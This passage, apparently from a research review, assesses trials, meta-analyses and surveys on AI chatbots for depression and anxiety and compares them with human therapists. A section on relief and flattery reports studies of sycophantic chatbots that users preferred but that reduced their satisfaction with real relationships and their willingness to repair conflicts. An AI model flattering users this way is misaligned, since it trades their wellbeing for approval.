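| McFadyen and colleagues (Limbic Care) | 540 | CBT workbook | 6 weeks | None |
| Yesil (maternal health chatbot) | 400 | Children's books | 12 months | 0.2 points, not significant |

### What happens when researchers pool the trials

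A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one average. Most meta-analyses of chatbots report Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for small samples and can be interpreted the same way. Below, a positive number means the chatbot or app did better than the comparison.

The newest meta-analysis of generative chatbots appeared in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026 and covers 20 randomised trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports an average effect on depression of 0.21 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, that is about one point on a 27-point scale. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not significant.

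Even the small effect on depression is uncertain. The confidence interval included zero when calculated with a more cautious method. Results also varied between trials more than chance would explain, so the average probably combines results from some chatbots that help and others that don't.

*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 meta-analysis of trials with university students, found that chatbots had an effect of 0.41 on depression and 0.44 on anxiety when the comparison group received little or nothing. When the comparison group used another conversational program, the chatbots had no reliable advantage, and the estimate for depression slightly favoured the other program (−0.17).

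Only two comparisons had this kind of active control, and the confidence interval was very wide, but the pattern matches the individual trials. Therabot and ChatMind did better than no treatment, Limbic Care did no better than a workbook, and ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT.

Which trials are most relevant depends on what the chatbot would replace. Waitlist trials are closer to the choice facing someone who would otherwise have no help, and they suggest that a chatbot is probably better than nothing. A health service choosing between an AI app and a cheap CBT workbook would learn more from the trials with active controls, which give little reason to expect greater relief from the app.

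**Length of follow-up.** *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an older meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people, which found effect sizes of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. The benefits peaked at about eight weeks, and three months after treatment there was no substantial effect on either condition. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* cites another meta-analysis, of 32 trials with 6,089 people, in which the short-term gains also did not consistently last.

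A chatbot's effect can fade because its users relapse or because the comparison group catches up, since many people recover with time. In the second case, the chatbot would still have helped by sparing its users some weeks of distress, but it wouldn't have changed their eventual symptoms.

**Risk of bias.** According to Yesil, reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials of generative chatbots as having a high risk of bias and only two as having a low risk. Two trials are too few to give a dependable estimate on their own. Participants know they are talking to a chatbot and usually rate their own symptoms, so anyone who expects it to help may report feeling better. An active control reduces this problem if people expect as much from it as from the chatbot.

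Dropout adds to the uncertainty, especially about whether benefits last, because the longer studies that could show this lose more people. Campbell cites a review that found average dropout of about 18% in chatbot studies shorter than eight weeks and 26.5% in longer ones.

**Depression and anxiety.** Chatbots that use CBT appear to help more with depression than with anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect of 0.40 for depression across ten studies and only 0.03 for anxiety across eight. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term gains for depression but mixed results for anxiety. Kai and the meta-analysis of student trials are exceptions to this pattern. Both involved students,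 but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

| What the researchers pooled | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots, 20 trials | 0.21 | 0.14, not significant |
| Chatbots for students, against little or no treatment | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Chatbots for students, against another conversational program | −0.17, not significant | No reliable effect |
| CBT chatbots, 8 to 10 studies | 0.40 | 0.03, not significant |
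| Older meta-analysis of chatbots, 18 trials | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Mental health apps of all kinds, 176 trials | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The last row comes from a 2024 meta-analysis with more than 20,000 participants, which Campbell summarises. Only about 5% of its apps used a chatbot. Those apps had a larger effect on depression (0.53) than apps overall, which suggested that conversation itself might help. The newer estimate of 0.21 for generative chatbots doesn't support that idea, though the trials had different comparison groups.

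Yesil warns that health systems may pay more for language models when simpler scripted programs work just as well. That may be true, but few studies have compared the two directly, as Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*.

### Who and what the trials leave out

**Severe illness and suicide risk.** Trials often leave out the people who most need to know whether a chatbot is safe for them. Limbic's trial excluded anyone who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, as well as heavy drinkers and people whose psychiatric medication had recently changed. Its participants averaged about 10 on the PHQ-9, around the usual cut-off for moderate depression. Kuta's team excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Therabot's participants were more depressed, but staff were ready to step in.

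Trials of this size also can't detect rare harms. None of the 322 people who used Limbic Care had a serious adverse event in six weeks, but by a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 322, or nearly 1 in 100. A harm that affected one user in a thousand would probably not appear in this trial, but it would affect 1,000 people on a service with a million users. Researchers therefore also test chatbots on simulated patients in crisis.

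**Long-term use.** Apart from the maternal health trial, treatment in these trials lasted between three and twelve weeks. Talking to ChatGPT every night for two years is quite different from spending an hour with an app over six weeks. The trials can't show whether nightly use over years gradually helps, makes people dependent or does neither.

These results may not hold in ordinary use. Therabot prompted people daily, and Kuta's team sent reminders twice a week. People who download an app on their own get no reminders from researchers and may give up sooner. Volunteers for these trials also tend to like the idea of AI therapy. In Kuta's trial, the average attitude to it at the start was about 3 out of 4, so the results are weak evidence about people who would rather not talk to a chatbot.

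Most products have not been tested in a trial. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a review in which only 16% of chatbot interventions based on language models had been rigorously tested to see whether they work.

The models in the published trials are also old. Limbic's trial ended in July 2024, and the ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial used GPT-4o between late 2024 and early 2025. Today's models are far more capable, so they may help people more than these results suggest. They may also hold people's attention for longer, which could be good or bad. Limbic's app held people's attention nearly four times as long as a PDF but didn't reduce their symptoms any further, so a chatbot that people prefer won't necessarily make them better.

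## How AI compares with human therapists

Readers rate single replies from AI at least as highly as replies from therapists, and in one study AI scored higher over whole text sessions. Researchers don't yet know whether patients improve as much with AI as with a therapist. Very few trials have randomly assigned people to one or the other. In those trials, the human help came from students, written feedback or group therapy rather than weekly individual sessions with an experienced therapist.

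News reports often treat these results as if they measured the same thing, but they can show different things:

- A comparison of single replies shows whether a piece of text reads as caring and competent. It can't show whether the advice suits the person, because the person never answers.
- A comparison of whole sessions shows whether a conversation follows good practice, such as exploring a thought before challenging it. It can't show whether the client does anything differently the next day.
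- A comparison of outcomes shows whether people get better over weeks or months. It takes much longer, and it usually can't show which part of the treatment helped.

### Single replies

The best-known comparison of replies, *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), used 18 short scenes from couple therapy. Thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, each wrote replies to nine scenes, and other experts in the group voted for the best reply to each. ChatGPT, using GPT-4, also wrote several replies to each scene, and the research team picked the best. A panel of 830 American adults were randomly shown either the therapist's or ChatGPT's reply to each scene, then rated it and guessed who had written it.

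The readers did little better than chance at telling whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written a reply. They correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's. In one scene 78% of readers recognised the therapist's reply, but in another only 33% did.

Readers also rated ChatGPT's replies higher than the therapists'. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including empathy and whether a good therapist would say it, for a total between 5 and 35. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the therapists 26.1. The paper calls this difference large (d = 1.63), but it is about a third of a point on each quality. A d of 1.63 would also imply that the ratings had a standard deviation of only about one point, which seems too small. The paper's own model predicts a standard deviation of about three points, which would make d about 0.5.

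ChatGPT had some advantages. Its replies were nearly twice as long, and its prompt defined most of the qualities that readers would score and told it to optimise them. The therapists also knew about the comparison, but busy clinicians may not have put their full effort into writing nine unpaid paragraphs. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues' *Correction* (2025) discloses that the lead researcher sees clients through his own therapy business, so any financial bias would more likely have favoured the therapists.

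Comparing single replies also obscures one of the main things therapists do, which is ask questions. In the comparison by Scholich and colleagues, therapists asked for more detail roughly twice as often as chatbots did. A therapist in a real session can build on the client's answer, but when the exchange ends after one reply, the question can look like a failure to help.

**What readers believed about the author.** Readers' guesses about who wrote a reply had a stronger link to their ratings than the actual author did:

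| Actual author | Average rating when readers guessed a therapist | Average rating when readers guessed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Therapist | 28.8 | 22.7 |

Replies that readers attributed to a therapist scored 5.7 points higher than those they attributed to ChatGPT. This gap was more than three times as large as the one between replies that therapists and ChatGPT actually wrote. Hatch and colleagues suggest that it may reflect dislike of the idea of ChatGPT as a therapist. But readers rated the replies before guessing who wrote them, so some may have guessed ChatGPT because they disliked a reply.

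A good reply also doesn't guarantee a useful conversation. Laura Vowels, who worked on the vignette study, later helped test Amanda, a relationship chatbot built on GPT-4o. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* (2025) reports that one session with Amanda helped people with a relationship conflict about as much as a journaling exercise did.

### Whole sessions

The strongest session-level result for AI comes from Limbic, the company behind the NHS intake chatbot and the Medicare phone service. Nature Medicine published its study, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues), in March 2026. Limbic's researchers registered their study plan in advance, according to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*.

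They recruited 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, and each had one live CBT session by text. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of therapist:

- an unmodified language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3)
- the same kind of model with software that Limbic calls the Limbic Layer
- one of six licensed CBT therapists

Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) compares the layer to a clinical supervisor who sits between the model and the client. The layer checks the client's message for emotional states, safety concerns and clinical patterns. The model then drafts a reply, which the layer reviews and refines before the client sees it.

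Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, the standard measure of how well someone delivers CBT. Models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than the same models without it, and the clinicians preferred them 83% of the time. Models with the layer also beat the therapists on every skill the clinicians assessed, including empathy. Limbic's summary of the study doesn't rank the therapists against the unmodified models, so it's unclear whether ordinary ChatGPT would have beaten them too.

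Limbic also reports that 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. This presumably means that they scored above the cutoff for the top 10%. If AI and the therapists had performed equally well, only about 10% of the AI sessions would have done so.

The human scores in this striking result come from only six therapists. If the average scores of licensed CBT therapists had a standard deviation of 6 points, the average for a group of six would typically miss the profession's average by about 2.4 points, no matter how many clients each therapist saw. The therapists also had to work by text with a stranger they would never meet again, conditions that suit a language model better than they suit most therapists.

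The clients noticed less of a difference than the clinicians did. They rated their alliance with the AI about the same as other clients rated theirs with a therapist. A system that follows CBT more closely should score well on a scale of CBT skill, but clients may not feel any better understood, and one session is too short to show whether they recover.

Limbic sells the technology that outperformed the therapists. Its press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, says its own team led the study. Blind rating makes it hard for a company to bias the scores, but bias could still enter through earlier choices, such as which therapists to hire and whether to hold the sessions by text. A repeat of the study by researchers with no stake in Limbic would therefore be very useful.

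The company supports the result with data on 8,920 people who used its app in ordinary life. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. But the layer is used mainly in structured therapy sessions, so people who chose to do more of these got more exposure, and they may have been more motivated from the start. Some users also had a human therapist through the NHS. When Limbic randomly assigned people to its app or a CBT workbook in 2024, both groups improved about equally.

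Other studies of sessions show a less clear advantage for AI. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) describes a survey in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees scored two text transcripts on the same CBT scale, one from ChatGPT and one from a human therapist. They rated the human higher, but with only one transcript from each, the result could reflect a good therapist or a poor ChatGPT session. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports on another comparison, in which a language model performed about as well as human practitioners overall but applied specific techniques less consistently.

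These results are consistent if an unmodified chatbot conducts a decent session and extra engineering makes it follow CBT more closely. Most of the evidence that the engineering does this comes from a company that sells it, and newer models may need less of it.

### Guided internet CBT as a reference point

Long before ChatGPT, researchers asked whether online treatment could match in-person treatment. In guided internet CBT, a patient works through lessons and exercises on a website, and a person reads the homework and writes back. *Internet Treatment for Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Robinson, Titov and colleagues, 2010) tested an Australian course of six online lessons with weekly homework over ten weeks. A clinician or technician contacted patients every week to offer support.

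A 2023 meta-analysis by Hedman-Lagerlöf and colleagues found guided internet-based CBT as effective as face-to-face therapy for a wide range of psychiatric and physical conditions, according to *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). The guide spends about 20 minutes a week on each patient, or three hours over a nine-week course, compared with seven and a half hours for nine ordinary 50-minute sessions.

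For people willing to try internet treatment, much of the benefit of CBT seems to come from the material and the practice, and a therapist in the same room isn't essential. A human guide can still help by spotting that a patient has misunderstood an exercise, suggesting a smaller step when a task was too frightening, and giving the patient a reason to hand in the next one. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Koelen and colleagues, in which human guidance worked slightly better than technological guidance at reducing symptoms and keeping people in treatment. Those studies predate ChatGPT, so the technology was presumably much simpler than a language model.

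If a language model could write the guide's feedback, the same course could reach many more people. Writing feedback is a narrower job than replacing a therapist, but it is much easier to test fairly, because the group with human feedback and the group with AI feedback can have the same lessons.

### Trials that measured outcomes

Most trials of AI therapy don't include a human therapist. A review of 16 randomised trials, *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms*, found that 12 compared AI with a waitlist, a different kind of AI program or self-help reading.

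The trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, published in October 2026, comes closest to a direct test. They gave a nine-week internet CBT course to Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of social situations. In some groups a human wrote the weekly feedback on patients' homework. In others a language model (GPT-5.1 for most of the trial) drafted it, and a licensed psychologist read every message before sending it but never changed any.

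The researchers ran a non-inferiority test to see whether AI was good enough. No trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal, so researchers set a margin, the largest disadvantage they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within the margin. Here the margin was 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points on a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68.

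Patients with AI feedback finished 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback, with a confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. Because that interval extends past the non-inferiority margin of 3.32 points, the trial did not establish that AI feedback was non-inferior, but it didn't show that it was worse either. A further analysis estimated a 79% chance that the true difference was within the margin, a 17% chance that AI feedback was meaningfully worse, and a 4% chance that it was meaningfully better.

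The trial had 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and only 96 of the 176 who received feedback completed the final questionnaire. Among those 96, the gap in favour of human feedback was 3.12 points after adjustment for starting scores, close to the margin. The main estimate of 1.15 points is probably more reliable because it also uses the weekly answers of people who later dropped out, but the larger figure is a reason not to call AI and human feedback equal.

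Ten of the 13 therapists who gave the human feedback were psychology students in their last semester of clinical training, so their feedback was not a gold standard. Another group took the same course without feedback and did about as well as the groups that received it. If feedback adds little to this course, AI feedback can match human feedback without being any good. The course itself clearly helped, since people who took it finished 13.6 points better than those on a waitlist.

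Conversation was a larger part of the treatment in a smaller Chinese trial. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, randomly assigned 90 young adults with anxiety to a chatbot running GPT-3.5, to human counsellors or to no treatment. Both treated groups had eight hour-long text sessions over four weeks and believed they were talking to AI. The counsellors were undergraduates with three months of training and a professional supervisor.

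Anxiety scores on the GAD-7 fell by 1.9 points with the chatbot and 3.6 with the students. Neither group finished significantly better than the people who got no treatment, although the students' clients did when the researchers left out the three people who quit. The clearest difference was in how much people felt they had gained, which the students' clients rated at 63.7 on average and the chatbot's users at 54.0, on a scale from 15 to 75. Both groups thought they were using a machine, so low expectations of a machine can't explain that gap.

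The trial has serious weaknesses. The researchers selected the sample retrospectively from a larger project and set no non-inferiority margin, and they tested GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. An anonymous reviewer objected in the journal's published *Review Reports* that training students to write like AI probably suppressed the empathy and flexibility that distinguish human therapy. If so, the trial understates how well the same students could have done writing in their own way.

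By contrast, in the Kai trial, by far the largest of these, students who used the chatbot did better on most measures than those in face-to-face group therapy. But students in group therapy share a therapist, so each gets less individual attention than in one-to-one therapy.

*Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* compared 300 users of a digital anxiety programme from ieso, a British company that provides typed CBT to NHS patients, with past patients who had face-to-face or typed CBT. For each user, the researchers looked for a patient with similar recorded characteristics, a method called propensity matching. They concluded that the programme's effectiveness was comparable to that of human care. Matching can't account for unrecorded differences, such as how keen someone was to try an app. The programme also included human support, so the study can't show how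 well the software would work alone.

### Why Therabot can't be ranked against psychotherapy

Few trials have compared AI directly with human therapists. Therabot's developers compared its result with results from separate trials of psychotherapy, but such comparisons can mislead because even waitlist groups can have very different outcomes from one trial to the next.

Two trials of social anxiety that used the same questionnaire and shared several researchers show how much this matters. People on the waitlist barely changed over nine weeks in the trial of AI feedback, but they improved by 0.54 standard deviations in four weeks in *Anna vs. Judith*, which assigned 102 adults to one of two AI therapies or a waitlist.

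People who used the two AI therapies in *Anna vs. Judith* improved by 0.79 and 0.72 standard deviations. Compared with the study's waitlist group, the effects were 0.43 and 0.18, and neither was statistically significant. If the waitlist group had not changed, the same improvements would have given effects of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so these programs could look weak or strong depending on how much the waitlist group improved.

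The Therabot trial may also have attracted different people than psychotherapy trials do. It recruited through social media advertisements for an AI treatment, while a clinic's patients may have been ill for longer or have tried other treatments without success. Psychotherapy trials often last longer, and some compare therapy with ordinary medical care, which is harder to beat than a waitlist. Comparing two published effect sizes directly doesn't adjust for any of these differences, though statisticians can adjust for some of them if they have data on each patient.

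### Is the relationship part of the treatment?

Many therapists would say that these comparisons miss the point. *The algorithmic patient*, an essay on AI and health psychology, describes a long-held view that people heal through an encounter with someone who is genuinely present and accepts them. On this view, the relationship is at least part of what makes people better, not just a pleasant way to deliver CBT exercises.

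Some evidence supports this argument. Therapies with very different theories and techniques tend to produce similar results, which suggests that much of their effect comes from what they have in common. Hatch and colleagues list the usual candidates, including alliance, empathy and the client's expectations. Clients who report a stronger alliance with their therapist also tend to improve more. If a bond with another person is part of what makes therapy work, a chatbot can't provide it however well it writes, because there is no person who cares what happens to the client.

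One reply is that the client's experience of the bond may be what helps, and that software can produce that experience. Limbic's clients rated their alliance with AI as highly as other clients rated theirs with therapists. In the Swedish trial, alliance scores did not differ significantly between patients who received AI feedback and those who received human feedback. *The algorithmic patient* acknowledges that some people find it easier to confide in something that can't judge them.

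The Swedish trial also tested whether it matters if patients believe their feedback comes from a person. Hlynsson and colleagues told half the patients with human feedback that it came from AI, and half of those with AI feedback that it came from a human. Everyone had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them. Before treatment, 74% of people had rated the course as more credible with human feedback. Yet what the researchers told them made no detectable difference to their symptoms or alliance scores.

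This evidence is weaker than it seems, because many patients didn't believe what they were told about who was writing to them, and patients who doubt that a human is there can hardly benefit from being told so. At the end, they rated how sure they were that a human had written to them, from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those told it was a human averaged only 46.5, compared with 26.5 for those told it was AI.

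Alliance scores partly reflect agreement on goals and tasks, so a clear and polite program can score well without much closeness. In *Anna vs. Judith*, people formed an alliance with both AI therapies early on and kept it, but neither therapy did significantly better than the waitlist by the end of treatment, so a good alliance score is not enough to show that a treatment works. In the Swedish trial, a stronger alliance did predict lower anxiety later, but the link was small, came from only 86 people and would not be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

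The human relationships in these studies were also limited. A student who sends one message a week, or a therapist who types to a stranger for a single session, has little chance to build the kind of relationship the argument is about. Equal results under these conditions suggest that AI can replace brief written support in a structured course, but they are much weaker evidence that it can replace a therapist whom a client has seen every week for two years.

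Symptom scores may leave out some of what clients want. An opinion article in MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, argues that people come to therapy to understand themselves, improve their relationships and raise their self-esteem, as well as to feel less depressed. It cites two national surveys by PsiAN, an American group that promotes psychotherapy and so has an interest in the answer, but the point is reasonable. A man whose PHQ-9 depression score falls by 5 points may still be having the same arguments with his wife. In the Chinese trial, people found the human counsellors better at emotional support and at prompting deeper reflection, even though they thought the counsellors were software. That supports the view that human skill matters, but GPT-3.5 was a weak model to compare them with, and the result is little evidence on whether clients need to know that a person is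 there.

### Dropout and cost

These trials show no sign that people leave AI treatment sooner than human treatment. In the Swedish trial, 48 of 88 patients in each of the AI and human feedback groups completed the final questionnaire, compared with 20 of 44 who had no feedback. In the Chinese trial, only three of 90 people dropped out. Participants there could use the chatbot only at scheduled times, which probably helped, so the result may not apply to an app that people can open whenever they like.

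None of these trials shows how the cost per recovery with AI compares with the cost with a therapist. Limbic advertises "90% lower costs per recovery", but that figure comes from its research on Limbic Access, an intake chatbot that sends people to human therapists, so it isn't an estimate of what AI therapy saves.

Cost per improved patient can also be misleading because it includes people who would have improved anyway. Suppose a course of therapy costs $1,000 and half of patients improve, while an AI course costs $100 and 35% improve. The cost per improved patient is $2,000 for therapy and about $286 for AI, so AI looks seven times cheaper. But if 30% would have improved with no treatment, therapy helped only 20% of patients and AI only 5%. The cost of each additional improvement is then $5,000 for therapy and $2,000 for AI. AI is still cheaper, but by much less, and it helps a quarter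 as many people.

Supervision further reduces the time saved. If a psychologist needs 5 minutes to check each week's feedback, which would take 20 minutes to write, a nine-week course saves 2 hours and 15 minutes per patient instead of 3 hours. The main reason for the check is to catch rare harmful messages. The psychologist in the Swedish trial approved every message unchanged, but the trial had 88 patients in its AI groups, too few to rule out such messages.

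## How users judge AI support

Most people who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice say it helped, but Americans as a whole are more likely to think that chatbots hurt people who use them this way. Both could be right, because users are rating advice they received themselves, while most of the public is judging how chatbots affect other people.

### Users and the public

In RAND's November 2025 survey, McBain and colleagues found that 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice considered it helpful. Most called it only somewhat helpful (66.7%), while 25.0% called it very helpful. HealthDay reports that 92.7% of users in RAND's earlier survey found the advice helpful, so ratings held steady while the number of users grew.

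RAND's question offered three answers, two of them favourable, with no neutral option and no way to say that the advice did harm. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports a survey of 349 chatbot users in Belgium that did include a neutral option. Of the 73 psychology students surveyed, 53% found chatbots helpful, 33% were neutral and 14% found them unhelpful. About 80% of the other 276 people found them helpful, but they had answered public calls for people who use chatbots for mental health support, which probably attracted satisfied users.

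Only 18% of the students would recommend a chatbot for mental health, and 40% would not. Many students must have found a chatbot helpful but still been unwilling to recommend one, so some of the difference in opinion between users and the public exists within individual users.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report what 3,488 US adults told Pew in June 2026 about people who use chatbots for support:

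| Chatbots used for | Mostly help | Mostly hurt | Unsure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 33% | 14% |
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 27% | 14% |

More people chose "hurt" than "help" each time, but they were never a majority. On depression, 47% took neither side.

When YouGov polled Americans in spring 2026, 66% said they would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist instead of an in-person visit if they were looking for therapy, and 23% said they would be comfortable. Most (55%) thought AI was worse than professionals at therapy, and 10% thought it was better. Only 6% said they had used AI for therapy, so most of these opinions came from people who hadn't tried it.

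YouGov asked people to compare AI with a therapist, whereas a teenager who tells RAND that a chatbot was somewhat helpful may be comparing it with having nobody to ask. The public may also give more weight to rare disasters. If a chatbot slightly helps 92 people out of 100 and contributes to one suicide attempt, it is reasonable to say it does more harm than good, even though nearly all its users would call it helpful.

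### Ratings of AI and human professionals

The Syracuse survey allows a closer comparison because the same people rated both kinds of help. Ueda and colleagues asked some respondents to imagine having a mental health concern and the others to imagine having suicidal thoughts. Each person rated seeking help from a professional and from generative AI on nine pairs of adjectives, such as "useless" and "useful". Averaging the nine ratings gave each kind of help a score from 1 to 7.

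Professionals scored 1.72 points higher than AI for a general concern (d = 1.20) and 2.00 points higher for suicidal thoughts (d = 1.36). Both gaps are very large. Neither professionals' scores nor AI's differed significantly between the two situations. The gap seems somewhat wider for suicidal thoughts, since the two confidence intervals don't overlap, though one might have expected a much bigger difference. Each person saw only one situation, so nothing prompted them to compare the two.

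Heavy users who imagined a general concern were the exception. These 56 people rated AI 5.56 and professionals 5.29. The difference was not significant, but the group is too small to show that they rate the two equally. Heavy users who imagined suicidal thoughts still preferred professionals.

On average, people who used AI for support thought better of it than non-users did, but the two groups rated professionals equally.

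### Why users are more positive

One possible reason for the high ratings is that people who dislike a chatbot stop using it, which leaves mostly satisfied people to answer surveys. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 270 adults in 29 countries who used ChatGPT for support, and left out anyone who had done so only once or twice. Only one respondent said it was not helpful at all. Selection is a weaker explanation for RAND's figure, because RAND counted everyone who had ever asked a chatbot for advice, including the 57% of users who hardly ever did.

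People who expect a chatbot to help are probably more likely to try one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared conversations with AI and with human partners, which averaged about 12 exchanges of messages. It concludes that AI support is better only when people choose it, but that it shifts their preferences even when they don't. If that is right, self-selection explains some of the enthusiasm for AI support.

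Experience with AI may correct a prejudice against it, but the evidence is mixed. YouGov found that 37% of adults under 30 would be comfortable with an AI therapist, up from 23% in August 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of this group who were very concerned that AI could make mental health problems worse rose from 29% to 45%.

In Pew's survey, 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt lonely people, compared with 32% of those 65 and over, although young adults use chatbots for support the most. The older group were more often unsure (40%, compared with 15% of the younger group). Among people who chose either "hurt" or "help", young adults were more likely to choose "help", both for loneliness (32%, compared with 26% of the older group) and for depression (36%, compared with 20%). Four in five adults under 30 have never used a chatbot for emotional support, so these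 non-users could account for all of the 49%.

### Relief and flattery

Users may also mistake immediate relief for lasting benefit, especially if the chatbot agrees with them. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it habitually agrees with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They randomly assigned people to an AI told to support their views, an AI told to challenge them, a neutral AI, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day.

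People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one, found it more helpful, and felt better after talking to it. But they did not feel better understood by other people, and they were no more open to the possibility of being wrong. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as friends and family.

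These effects were small (d around 0.2 for both satisfaction and advice-seeking). The researchers made one AI agreeable on purpose, so the trial can't show how much ordinary ChatGPT flatters people or whether flattery affects depression. But it shows that people can rate an AI as more helpful without getting the wider benefits that support from other people usually brings.

In another of the team's studies, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This group tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice.

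*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic AI more, rated its replies higher and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to repair a conflict they had discussed with it, perhaps partly because its replies mentioned the other person less often. A man who describes an argument with his wife may prefer a reply that takes his side, but one that asks how she saw it is more likely to help the marriage.

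McBain and colleagues suggest that flattery may explain some of the high ratings in RAND's survey. This is plausible, but they did not measure the quality of the advice. Scholich and colleagues found that chatbots from 2024 praised or affirmed something about the client an average of 2.3 times per conversation, compared with 0.8 times for therapists. Some affirmation is good care. A woman ashamed of her panic attacks, for example, may well need reassurance. But a chatbot may also reassure people who need to hear that they are wrong.

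### Helpfulness, trust and alliance

Ratings of helpfulness, trust and alliance measure different things, though surveys often treat them as signs of the same thing. Perceived helpfulness is a user's opinion of whether the support was useful. Trust is a willingness to rely on the chatbot, and it can be partial. For example, someone may tell ChatGPT a secret but not believe what it says about medication. Alliance scores partly reflect the user's bond with the chatbot, which the user can feel even if the advice doesn't help.

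People may also keep using a chatbot they don't trust, so continued use is poor evidence of trust. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used interviews, diaries and focus groups over six months to study 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for support. Many worried about privacy, flattery or becoming dependent, but continued because they had no other support as cheap or as easy to reach.

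The Belgian researchers measured alliance with six statements, with total scores ranging from 6 to 42. The students averaged 26.4 and the other users 29.1, not far above the midpoint of 24. People with higher scores used chatbots more often, but the correlations were modest (0.36 and 0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A stronger bond may lead people to use chatbots more often, or frequent use may strengthen the bond.

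Users' ratings of satisfaction, trust and alliance cannot prove a clinical benefit. Suppose a student with panic attacks uses a chatbot during her exams. She likes its breathing exercises, trusts it and feels that it is on her side. If she has fewer attacks a month later, her opinion of the chatbot cannot show whether the exercises worked or the attacks eased because the exams were over. In the Therabot trial, the evidence of benefit came from comparing users with a waitlist group, not from the high alliance scores.

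*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which chatbots reduced symptoms but did not significantly improve overall psychological wellbeing.

### What users value

Availability matters most to users in the Belgian survey, and cost matters less than one might expect:

| Reason for using a chatbot | Students | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | 63% | 70% |
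| Easier than talking to a real person | 47% | 38% |
| Gives good support | 25% | 52% |
| Anonymous | 33% | 26% |
| Free or cheaper than professional care | 19% | 33% |

Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK with diagnosed conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. One woman turned to ChatGPT during a family conflict because she would have had to wait at least four months for professional help. A man found it easier to discuss sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot than with a doctor. Another told ChatGPT things he had held back from his therapist, because he knew it wouldn't judge him. Some liked typing at their own pace instead of having to find the right words in a session.

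Cost was a bigger obstacle for some of the Americans in the study by Vecchione and colleagues. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate from BetterHelp. Others didn't want to tire their friends with the same problems. Most had started using a chatbot for work, study or planning and only gradually began to confide in it.

The British users considered chatbots useful for everyday worries but not for a suicidal crisis, severe trauma or complicated problems with other people. Most were imagining what they would do in a crisis, though, and people don't always keep to such limits. One woman in the survey by Luo and colleagues wrote that she vents to ChatGPT when she feels suicidal and can't tell anyone without worrying them.

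### What puts users off

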